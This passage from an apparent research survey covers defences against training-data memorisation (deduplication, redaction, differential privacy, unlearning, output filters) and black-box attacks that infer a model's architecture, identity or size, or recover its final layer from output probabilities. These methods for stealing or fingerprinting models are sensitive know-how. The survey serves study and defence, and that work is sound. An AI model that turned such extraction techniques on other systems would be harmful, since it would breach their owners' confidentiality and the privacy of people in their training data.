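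Deduplication helped the Pythia models much less. The 12-billion-weight version had memorised 1.62% of its training sequences. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman et al., 2023) found that versions trained on deduplicated data memorised only slightly less. Those versions went through their data one and a half times, which may have offset some of the gain. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) attributes the small benefit to deduplication that was too coarse. It also reports that the deduplicated models emitted training text at a higher rate, although the total amount that could be extracted fell a little. The tenfold improvement therefore depends on how finely a developer searches for repeats.

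Even a fine search misses copies that differ by a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They measured memorisation by how well membership inference could tell the inserted sequences from new ones. The AUC was 0.59 with one copy and 0.90 with ten identical copies. When they replaced four tokens in each extra copy, the AUC was still 0.87, so the altered copies had about nine tenths of the effect of exact ones. Spacing the four replacements evenly could keep the copies from sharing any run of 50 tokens, so the usual filter would have missed them.

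Almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile have at least one such near-copy, with no more than four tokens changed. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), later work found that copies with 10% of their text altered keep 60–80% of their effect on memorisation. A looser filter would catch more near-copies but also delete more text that merely looks similar. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that for more capable models, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates.

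Deleting every copy of a passage from the training data also doesn't always stop a model from completing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model, listed the 50-token sequences it could complete exactly, deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, mostly sequences that had near-copies elsewhere in the data or were predictable, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that partly matched, the figure fell to about 1%.

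They also showed that a model can learn a whole passage from overlapping fragments. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated an experiment of this kind, and the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen any of them word for word. The experiment used deliberately constructed data, so it doesn't show how often fragments combine in ordinary text.

Deduplication also does little to protect a secret that occurs only once, or a short one that occurs in many different contexts. For example, removing repeated 50-token passages would not remove a phone number that appears at the foot of 50 different emails.

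### Redacting personal data

Developers can also delete or mask personal details, often with programs that look for patterns such as the layout of an email address. *PANOPTICON* (2026) points out that fixed patterns let unusual cases through. A program that looks for ten digits will miss a telephone number written out in words, and one that looks for names will miss a description that identifies one person, such as "the only midwife in the village". Even a filter that catches 99% of 10 million phone numbers leaves 100,000 in the data.

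Google says it filtered certain personal information out of the training data for its open Gemma 2 models, but its researchers still found memorised text in them. They tested for text of all kinds, so the result does not show how many personal details got through the filter. Redaction has a clear advantage over every later defence, because no attack on the model can recover a number if its only mention was removed from the training data. This depends on the filter detecting the number.

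### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not require anyone to know which records are sensitive. It limits the effect of every record equally. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. A larger ε allows the record to have a larger effect. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit set by ε, and developers usually set it far below one in a million. When ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference.

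The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Whatever method an attacker uses, it amounts to a rule that says "member" for some possible models and "non-member" for the rest. Let S be the models for which the rule says "member". If the record was in the training data, the chance of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

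true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.74% of members (e^2 ≈ 7.39 times the false-positive rate), ignoring δ. On an unprotected image classifier, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% at the same false-positive rate. The limit holds even for attackers who have the weights, know every other training record and have unlimited computing power, so it also covers those who can only query the model.

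The same inequality limits extraction. If a model that never trained on a random six-digit number would print it with probability one in a million, a model trained on it with ε = 2 will print it with probability at most about 7.4 in a million.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who accepts more false positives. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the limit on the share of members the attacker can correctly flag rises to 74%. A flag can multiply the odds that a person is a member by up to 7.39, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 0.7%, and a probability of 50% to 88%. At ε = 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, and the formula no longer limits an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These figures describe the worst case, and real attacks may be much less successful.

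### How private training works

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary training step as follows.

1. The program draws a batch at random, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, which is the list of weight changes that the example calls for.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
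4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the expected batch size. It then updates the weights.

In symbols, the update uses

g = (1/B) × (Σ clipped gradients + noise), where the noise for each weight has standard deviation σC

Clipping ensures that no example, however unusual, can shift the sum by more than C. σ sets the size of the noise relative to C, and the noise makes a shift of size C hard to detect.

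A separate calculation, called accounting, tracks the total privacy loss over the run. If each of 100,000 steps had an ε of 0.001, simple addition would give a total of 100, which is practically no protection. But the losses partly cancel, because some steps happen to make the record's presence look more likely and others less. A standard theorem that allows for this gives a total of about 2.2, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes a tighter accounting method that accumulates the privacy loss step by step, and uses it to choose enough noise for a target ε.

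Private training works best with very large batches, because the noise does not grow with the number of examples. For a model with a billion weights and σ = 0.61, the noise has a total length of about 19,000 times C. The gradients of 1,000 examples add up to at most 1,000 times C, far less than the noise, while those of 500,000 examples can add up to 500,000 times C.

A mistake in any of these steps can void the guarantee. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, says that the components must fit together closely and that existing training libraries make this hard to build and check.

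### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, which it described as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

The team tested for memorisation by running the usual 50-token completion test on about a million samples of training text. They found no exact matches and no near matches (continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%). Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. The formal guarantee also covers information that the model holds but does not output, within the limits set by ε.

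The loss in ability was considerable. The table compares VaultGemma with a recent Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. TriviaQA contains factual questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and ARC-E contains easy school science questions.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
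| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

The loss is largest on facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write encyclopaedia articles, split the results into single claims and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles were all written after its training ended. VaultGemma made false statements in place of the facts it had failed to learn, instead of simply leaving them out.

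The researchers suggest that this happens because private training spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, so wrong ones come up more often. They also trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. These thresholds probably don't carry over to large training runs, since VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2. But some loss is still expected under Feldman's long-tail argument, because a procedure that limits the effect of each record can't fully learn from a useful example that occurs only once.

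Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, reply that researchers can narrow the gap systematically. Their formulas predict how well a private model will perform with a given amount of data, computing power and privacy. The main lesson is to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. The formulas predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%, which shows that the team can plan such training well, but not that a private model can match the best ordinary ones.

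No developer seems to have published a model larger than VaultGemma that is private from the start. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example. Google has gone further with fine-tuning, and *JAX-Privacy* reports privately fine-tuning models with several billion weights on thousands of machines.

Private fine-tuning takes less computation, but it protects only the data used for fine-tuning, and whatever the model memorised earlier remains. This suits a hospital that wants to adapt an existing model to its own notes, since the notes are what it has to protect. The loss in accuracy can still be large. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on recent articles about AI. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims were correct. Afterwards, the figure was 37.7% without privacy and 31.6% with privacy at ε =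 8, so private training had added no measurable factual knowledge.

### One sequence or one person

The protection a given ε provides depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma counts each 1,024-token sequence as a record, so its guarantee compares a model trained on a given sequence with one that was not. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model responds essentially as if it had not been trained on that sequence, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it.

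For someone who appears in *k* sequences, the general guarantee is *k* times as loose, because removing that person means changing *k* records. With three sequences, an ε of 2 becomes 6, and an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% may find up to 40% of such people. With four, ε becomes 8, and there is effectively no limit on the share that such an attack may find. A person who appears in thousands of sequences has no meaningful formal protection.

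This matters even for a single document, because the VaultGemma team split long documents across several sequences, and their sampling could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

Developers can instead make the unit a person, by grouping everything that comes from one user and limiting the whole group's effect on the model. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where the data map clearly to users, as with messages typed on a phone. Web text does not map clearly to users. Even where data do, the mapping shows who wrote a message, not whom it is about. If 30 colleagues discuss a patient by email, that patient would still appear in 30 people's data.

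Defenders of sequence-level protection can answer that it covers the records other methods handle worst. Deduplication doesn't protect a password that occurs only once, and redaction may miss it, but differential privacy protects it without anyone having to find it. Widely repeated information is also more likely to be public already. These methods work better together, since thorough deduplication reduces the number of sequences in which a private fact appears.

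### Unlearning

People may ask for a record to be deleted after a model has been trained. The most reliable response is to remove the record from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this costs far too much to do for every request. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the trained model's weights. A simple version reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less probable, and trains further on other text to preserve the model's general abilities.

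Chatbot training suppressed book text in Llama 3.1 405B, but fine-tuning brought much of it back. Unlearning that only suppresses an answer could fail in the same way. Text can also seem to fade from a model during ordinary training, then become retrievable later without the model seeing it again.

Tests that only prompt the model for the deleted information would miss this. In a 2025 critique cited in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues call unlearning benchmarks weak measures of progress. A stricter test would fine-tune the altered model on unrelated text and check whether the passage returns.

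Unlearning can also draw attention to what it removes. Someone who has both the old and new versions of a model can compare the probabilities each assigns to a record. A sharp drop suggests that the record was in the training data and that somebody asked for its removal.

The best defence of unlearning is that critics should compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted text, because even a retrained model can complete some of the deleted passages, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found. If the unlearned model produces a passage no more readily than the retrained one, both before and after fine-tuning, unlearning has achieved as much as deleting the record from the training data could. Checking this requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid, so researchers can do it only on models small enough to train twice.

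### Refusals and output filters

Developers also train chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text or private details. This training changes the weights, but the Llama results suggest that much of the memorised text remains in them. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those that match protected text, leaving the weights unchanged.

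Refusal training and output filters can fail independently. In the book experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning overcame the refusal training, but output filters still lowered some of Gemini's scores. Fine-tuning could not disable the filters because they were not part of the model.

A filter that looks for exact matches will miss close ones. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work by Daphne Ippolito and others, who found that models often produce near-copies of their training text. Filtering private information is harder still. To block particular phone numbers, the company has to keep a list of them, which becomes a target for theft. If it blocks everything that looks like a phone number, the chatbot can't give out a restaurant's number either. And if a filter blocks only training text, a user who submits a passage and sees the answer cut off learns that the passage was probably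 in the training data.

Companies accused of copyright infringement have nonetheless cited these safeguards in their defence, and there are good practical reasons to use them. Most of the harm happens when a user receives the text, and a filter can block it before then. An operator can add a new entry to the filter within minutes, and the model keeps all its abilities. But every answer has to pass through the filter, so a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model must also filter the answers from their versions.

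## Predicting the design of a hidden network from its answers

Defences against memorisation protect training records but do not hide how a developer built the network. Two networks may both classify a handwritten 7 correctly, but one may give most of the remaining probability to 1 while the other spreads it over 1, 2 and 9. If networks with the same design tend to err in similar ways, an outsider can learn the patterns from networks of known design and look for them in a hidden one.

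Oh and colleagues tested this idea on thousands of digit classifiers. They recorded each network's answers and used them to train a metamodel, a classifier that predicts a model's attributes from its answers. The approach resembles the use of shadow models in membership inference, where the attacker also learns from models whose secrets they know.

### Twelve attributes and 11,282 networks

All the networks were trained on MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and all had the same basic structure. Each began with two to four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Next came two to four fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and then a final layer that scored the ten digits.

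Within this outline the researchers varied 12 attributes. Eight are features of the architecture, such as the number of layers. Two, the optimiser and the batch size, concern the training procedure. The other two are the amount of training data and which part of MNIST it came from.

The options allow 18,144 combinations, and each can start from 1,000 different random seeds. The researchers trained 10,000 of these networks, at about five minutes each, which took 40 days of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU). They discarded networks with less than 98% accuracy, which left 8,582. They then grouped networks that differed only in their random seed into ensembles, which answer jointly, raising the total to 11,282. They trained the metamodels on 5,000 of these and used another 1,000 as the hidden targets. Accuracy on digits was nearly the same whatever the attributes, so a metamodel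 could not predict the attributes well from accuracy alone.

### Three ways to question a network

The researchers named their metamodels kennen, German for "to know". The simplest version, kennen-o, reads a network's answers to a fixed set of ordinary digit images. With 100 images and ten probabilities per image, each network yields 1,000 numbers. The metamodel, itself a small neural network, turns them into predictions of all 12 attributes at once. Training adjusts the metamodel's weights, θ, to minimise

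average over training networks f of Σₐ L(mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀₀)), yₐ)

Here f(x₁) is the network's answer to the first image, mₐ is the metamodel's prediction for attribute *a*, and yₐ is the attribute's true value. L is the loss for one attribute, and the sum runs over all 12.

The second version, kennen-i, has no separate reader. It designs a single image for which the hidden network's predicted digit gives away one attribute. For max pooling (a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch), the researchers looked for an image that networks with pooling classify as "1" and networks without it classify as "0". They started from an ordinary digit and adjusted its pixels to minimise

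average over training networks f of L(f(x), yₐ)

where yₐ is now the digit that stands for the attribute's value. Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights, whereas this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. It needs the gradients of the researchers' own networks, but only one answer from the hidden network.

Each such image reveals one attribute, with at most ten possible values. The combined version, kennen-io, avoids both limits by minimising the first formula over the 100 images and θ together. The researchers first train the reader on ordinary images, then alternate between improving the images and the reader. The images no longer look like normal digits, so a provider that monitors incoming queries could notice them more easily.

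The table shows each metamodel's accuracy in per cent. kennen-o and kennen-io received full probabilities for 100 images, while kennen-i received only the most probable digit for one image per attribute.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-i | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (the rule applied to each unit's sum) | ReLU, PReLU, ELU, tanh | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
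| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | Yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Max pooling | Yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Filter width in pixels | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Number of weights | Eight sizes, about 16,000 to 2 million | 12.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
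| Ensemble | Yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | All, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Part of the training data | Seven options | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| **Average** | | **34.9** | **73.4** | **52.7** | **80.1** |

Surprisingly, even the optimiser can be predicted, although it plays no part once training ends. Evidently, different optimisers lead to weights that produce recognisably different answers. Ensembles were the hardest to detect.

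The mistakes suggest that the metamodels picked up real effects of the design. The metamodels confused networks with two and three layers more often than networks with two and four, which is expected if depth changes the answers gradually. Accuracy stopped improving after about 500 queries, but it was still rising with the number of training networks when the researchers ran out of them. An attacker with the computing power to train more networks could probably do better.

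### What a single label reveals

Kennen-o does almost as well with rankings of the digits (69.7%) as with full probabilities. It reaches 54.4% with only the least likely digit for each image, but barely beats chance with only the most likely digit (39.5%).

Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single-label answers already reveal a great deal about a network, but this is based on the least likely label, which services seldom return. The most likely label is uninformative because every network in the set is at least 98% accurate, so nearly all of them give the same answer to an ordinary digit image. Adding the second most likely label helped far more than adding any later one.

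The kennen-i result is better evidence that label-only access can reveal a network's design. The method used only the top label and still averaged 52.7%. It did best on pooling and filter width, which affect how a network handles shapes. Hiding the scores therefore stops most of the leakage from ordinary images, but not from images designed to make different networks give different labels.

### Networks unlike the practice set

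An attacker may not have practised on anything quite like the hidden network. To simulate this, the researchers kept some attribute values out of the metamodel's training set and tested it only on networks that had them. They reported the normalised accuracy on the remaining attributes:

(accuracy on unlike networks − chance) / (accuracy on similar networks − chance)

A score of 100% means that the mismatch did not reduce accuracy, and 0% means that the metamodel did no better than chance. kennen-io scored 92.0% when it was trained on networks with two or three convolutional layers and tested on networks with four. Its lowest score, 70.0%, came when both the optimiser and the batch size were absent from the training networks. Based on the overall averages, a score of 70% would correspond to an accuracy of about 66.5%, down from 80.1%. kennen-o scored between 64.2% and 87.5%.

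These tests change one or two attributes at a time. Every network still followed the same outline and learned from MNIST digits, even when the two groups trained on different quarters of the collection. The results show that the attack can still work when the attacker's practice set has a few gaps, but an attacker facing a real service would usually know much less.

### From a known design to adversarial examples

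The researchers also tried kennen-o on 19 published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The networks belong to five families, such as ResNet and DenseNet, whose members share a basic design but differ in size. The metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% of the time with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then used the prediction to create adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. The changes to these photographs were almost invisible. Computing such changes normally requires the target's gradients. An attacker without the gradients can compute the changes on other networks and use them against the target, which works better when those networks belong to the same family as the target.

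| What the attacker knows | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the family, so uses several families | 82.2% |
| The family predicted by kennen-o | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The exact network and its weights | 100% |

Predicting the network's family helped the attacker nearly as much as knowing it, but the benefit was small. The attack already worked well without the prediction, and most of the gap between it and an attack with full access to the network remained. These figures also include ordinary mistakes, since the networks misclassified roughly 30% to 40% of the unaltered photographs.

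The benefit also depended on the target. In a separate comparison, attacks built on other ResNets fooled a ResNet on 87% of images, compared with 75% for attacks built on a mixture of families. For SqueezeNet, a family with only two members in the set, the mixture worked better (70% compared with 64%).

A better attack can also protect privacy. Oh and colleagues point out that people could make adversarial changes to their photographs to stop automatic systems from recognising the faces in them, and that knowing more about the recogniser would make these changes more reliable.

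### When the training data are unknown

These experiments assume that the attacker can train similar networks on the same data as the target. That is easy with MNIST and ImageNet, which are public, but a company's training data usually aren't.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed in *DREAM* that kennen's accuracy depends heavily on this assumption. They trained a kennen metamodel on networks that classify cartoons, then used it to predict nine attributes of other networks. It was about 80% accurate on networks also trained on cartoons, but only about 40% accurate on networks trained on photographs or sketches of the same kinds of object, which is no better than guessing.

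Their own method, DREAM, requires the attacker to know which categories the service can return, but not what data the service was trained on.

1. The attacker collects images of those categories in several styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and trains thousands of networks of known design on each style.
2. A network called the generator converts each classifier's answers into a shorter list of numbers. Other networks, called discriminators, try to tell from these numbers which style the classifier trained on.
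3. Training rewards the generator for defeating the discriminators, so it gradually removes the traces of style. A metamodel learns at the same time to predict the attributes from the same numbers, which pushes the generator to keep the traces of design.
4. The attacker passes the hidden network's answers through the generator and the metamodel.

DREAM's average accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 56.9% in seven tests, each on networks trained on a dataset that the metamodel had not seen. A version of kennen trained on the same mixture of styles scored 43.3% to 50.2%, and chance was 39.8%. DREAM also beat kennen on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, by 47.2% to 42.1%. Chance in that test was 27.9%.

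DREAM consistently improves on kennen but recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Its averages are 8 to 17 points above chance, whereas kennen-o was 38.5 points above chance in the original study. A few attributes remained easy to predict. On one set of handwritten characters, for example, DREAM detected batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values between layers, 91% of the time. Most predictions of the optimiser or the number of layers were only modestly better than chance.

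Even unreliable predictions may help someone copy a model. In one test on digits, Li and colleagues trained copies of a network that was 86.4% accurate. A copy with a randomly chosen design reached 45.9%, one with the design DREAM predicted reached 62.8%, and one with the true design reached 68.5%.

The main obstacle to using either method on larger models is the amount of computing required. Each of DREAM's experiments on photographs, cartoons and sketches needed about 13,000 small networks, or roughly 45 days on a single GPU. Nobody can afford to train thousands of large language models to learn how their designs affect their answers.

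### Which language model is answering

Researchers who study language models have therefore turned to the narrower problem of recognising a model that is already known. If a service runs an unmodified open model, its design is public and anyone can download the weights. An attacker who recognises the model can then compute adversarial inputs with full access to it, which made the attack succeed every time in the ImageNet experiment.

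LLMmap, an early system, trains a classifier on models' answers to chosen prompts. According to *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), the prompts include knowledge questions, safety-related requests and text in mixed languages. LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight queries.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, uses no trained classifier. He asked 94 models 96 questions such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet", told them to reply with one word, and repeated each question eight times. These questions have no right answer, so single words reveal more than top labels did in the digit experiments. Most models share the popular answers, but each also repeatedly gives some unusual ones.

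To identify a hidden model, Parikh compares its answers with each candidate's profile, a count of how often that candidate gave each answer. The candidate's score is the sum, over all the answers received, of

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

where *n* is how often the candidate gave this answer, *N* is the number of answers in its profile for the question, and *V* is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave. The added 0.1 prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling a candidate out.

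Suppose the hidden model answers "petrichor" when asked for a smell. One candidate gave that answer five times out of eight, another never gave it, and *V* is 20. The fractions are 5.1/10 and 0.1/10, so this answer favours the first candidate over the second by 51 to 1.

The method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from answers to ten different questions and 92.5% of the time from 40, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Unusual answers helped a lot. A simpler method that only counted matches with each model's most common answers was right 76% of the time with 40 answers. Parikh also queried ten of the models through a different host, under code names, and identified all ten using the full set of questions.

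Text that the provider adds can mislead the method. In a test of 14 models, short system prompts lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 points. A more basic limit is that it always picks one of the models it has profiled, so it would assign an unknown model to its closest relative. Another system, FLIPS, asks for random-looking strings of ones and zeros. Parikh reports that it identified 90% of cases in a test that allowed for unknown models.

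### Checking what a provider sells

Several companies may offer the same open model at very different prices, and a customer can't see which model is running. A provider could save money by storing the weights less precisely or by substituting a cheaper model. Parikh checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, each listed as serving one of 13 open models. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 endpoints matched the listed model.

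One of the other four endpoints advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4. It gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The billing records also pointed to Gemma 4, because different models split text into different tokens. The endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts. Llama 4 Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and within a week of Parikh's report the endpoint was no longer listed.

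The other mismatches are less clear. An endpoint that advertised Kimi K2.5 resembled that model's predecessor, Kimi K2. Other providers' copies of K2.5 did too when Parikh turned off their reasoning mode, so having that mode off would explain the result. He could not determine what the remaining two endpoints were serving.

An auditor who only tests whether two endpoints behave differently would be more likely to accuse honest providers. Parikh cites Model Equality Testing, which found that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints gave a different range of answers from Meta's original weights. This may be useful for a customer to know, but it doesn't show that anyone swapped the model. A later study, AgentProv, reports that the same test wrongly rejects the genuine model 67% of the time when a provider adds a hidden prompt.

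Token counts are not enough by themselves either. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test for whether two models belong to the same family. The test worked perfectly on the data used to develop it, but on new data it could assess only half of the cases, and among those it detected only half of the related pairs. The case against the supposed Llama endpoint is much stronger because the word answers, the name and the token counts all pointed to one particular model.

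Auditors also want to know whether a company built its model on someone else's. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model. On Parikh's questions, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that one came from the other. Text added to Palmyra's input may have influenced its answers.

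All these checks become less reliable if providers know about them. A dishonest provider could recognise the published questions, send them to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Parikh suggests keeping a changing set of secret questions, but he has not tested this defence.

### Estimating a model's size

Developers of leading closed models rarely publish how many weights their models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the number from how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it has to store it, and storing more facts takes more weights.

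The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, of which 1,311 remained after ambiguous ones were removed. On 93 open models of known size, the share of correct answers rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. A closed model's size can be estimated from its score using the same relationship. Because the relationship is logarithmic, a score that is five percentage points too high roughly doubles the estimated size.

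When the procedure estimated the number of weights in each open model from the other 92, it came within a factor of two for 72% of them. For closed models, the 90% ranges extend about a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is estimated to have 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models have more than a trillion weights, so the largest estimates are even less certain than their ranges suggest.

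A model that declines to answer looks smaller than it is. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 892 billion weights for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, but the later version refuses far more questions. The paper therefore treats the figures for cautious models as lower bounds. The method can also overestimate size, and it put Nvidia's 70-billion-weight Nemotron at about 490 billion. So an estimate for a single closed model is only a rough guide to its size, even if the model answers freely.

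Memorised text can also indicate a model's size, since larger models usually memorise more. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gives a model fragments of well-known texts, checks whether it predicts the next token, and uses the results to rank models by size and calculate cautious lower bounds. The method needs only text output, so providers can't block it by withholding log probabilities.

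The time a service takes to reply may also reveal its design. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, approximate the response time for a long prompt as

time = β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the prompt length in tokens, and *d* is the hidden dimension, the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. The constants α and β come from timing open models of known design. The researchers estimate *d* from the log probabilities of sampled tokens, measure how response time grows with prompt length, and solve for L. A standard formula for the layout of a language model then converts L and *d* into a total number of weights. Errors carry over from one step to the next. If the estimate of *d* is 20% too low, the estimate of L comes out 25% too high.

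Across 32 open models, estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion weights, estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The timing step takes only 10 million tokens, but estimating the hidden dimension typically took about 400 billion, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens.

Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves, on a system whose speed they could calibrate. They did not test the method on a commercial service, where response times also depend on the service's hardware and on how many other customers are using it. Earlier attacks found the hidden dimension exactly and with far fewer tokens, but relied on API features that most providers have since restricted.

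## Recovering one layer of a language model from its output probabilities

Two teams independently found a way to calculate a language model's hidden dimension from its output probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used it on five OpenAI models and also recovered the entire final layer of two of them, apart from one ambiguity that no query can resolve. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, applied the same idea to OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo.

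### Why the logits can't vary freely

Both attacks rely on the last step of a language model's calculation. The earlier layers turn the input text into a hidden vector h, a list of numbers whose length is the hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights, W, to get the logits:

z = W h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden vector. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and the hidden vector has 8,192 numbers. All 128,256 logits depend on the same 8,192 numbers, so they can't vary independently.

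Suppose a much smaller model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. The table shows its weights and the logits from four queries. In the first query, token E gets a logit of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

| Token | Row of W | Query 1, h = (1, 2) | Query 2, h = (3, 1) | Query 3, h = (2, −1) | Query 4, h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
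| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 11 |

An outsider sees only the four columns of logits. The third column is the second minus the first, and the fourth is the sum of the first two. The rank of a table is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column you can make by scaling and adding the remaining ones. Here it is 2, and further queries would not raise it. If the five logits could vary freely, four queries would almost certainly give a rank of 4.

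The rank cannot exceed the hidden dimension, and equals it if the queries produce varied enough hidden vectors and no column of W is a linear combination of the others. Log probabilities work as well as logits, because subtracting each column's average removes the unknown constant by which they differ. In the example, the rank is still 2 after this subtraction.

### Finding the dimension in noisy data

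APIs return rounded numbers, and even tiny errors prevent any column of the table from being an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits a table into a sum of independent patterns. Each singular value measures the size of one pattern.

In the example, the singular values are 17.7, 4.2, 0 and 0, so two patterns account for all the data. An error of about 0.01 in each logit would raise the two zeros to about 0.01 or 0.02, still less than a hundredth of 4.2. The outsider estimates the hidden dimension by finding the largest proportional drop between consecutive singular values and counting the values before it.

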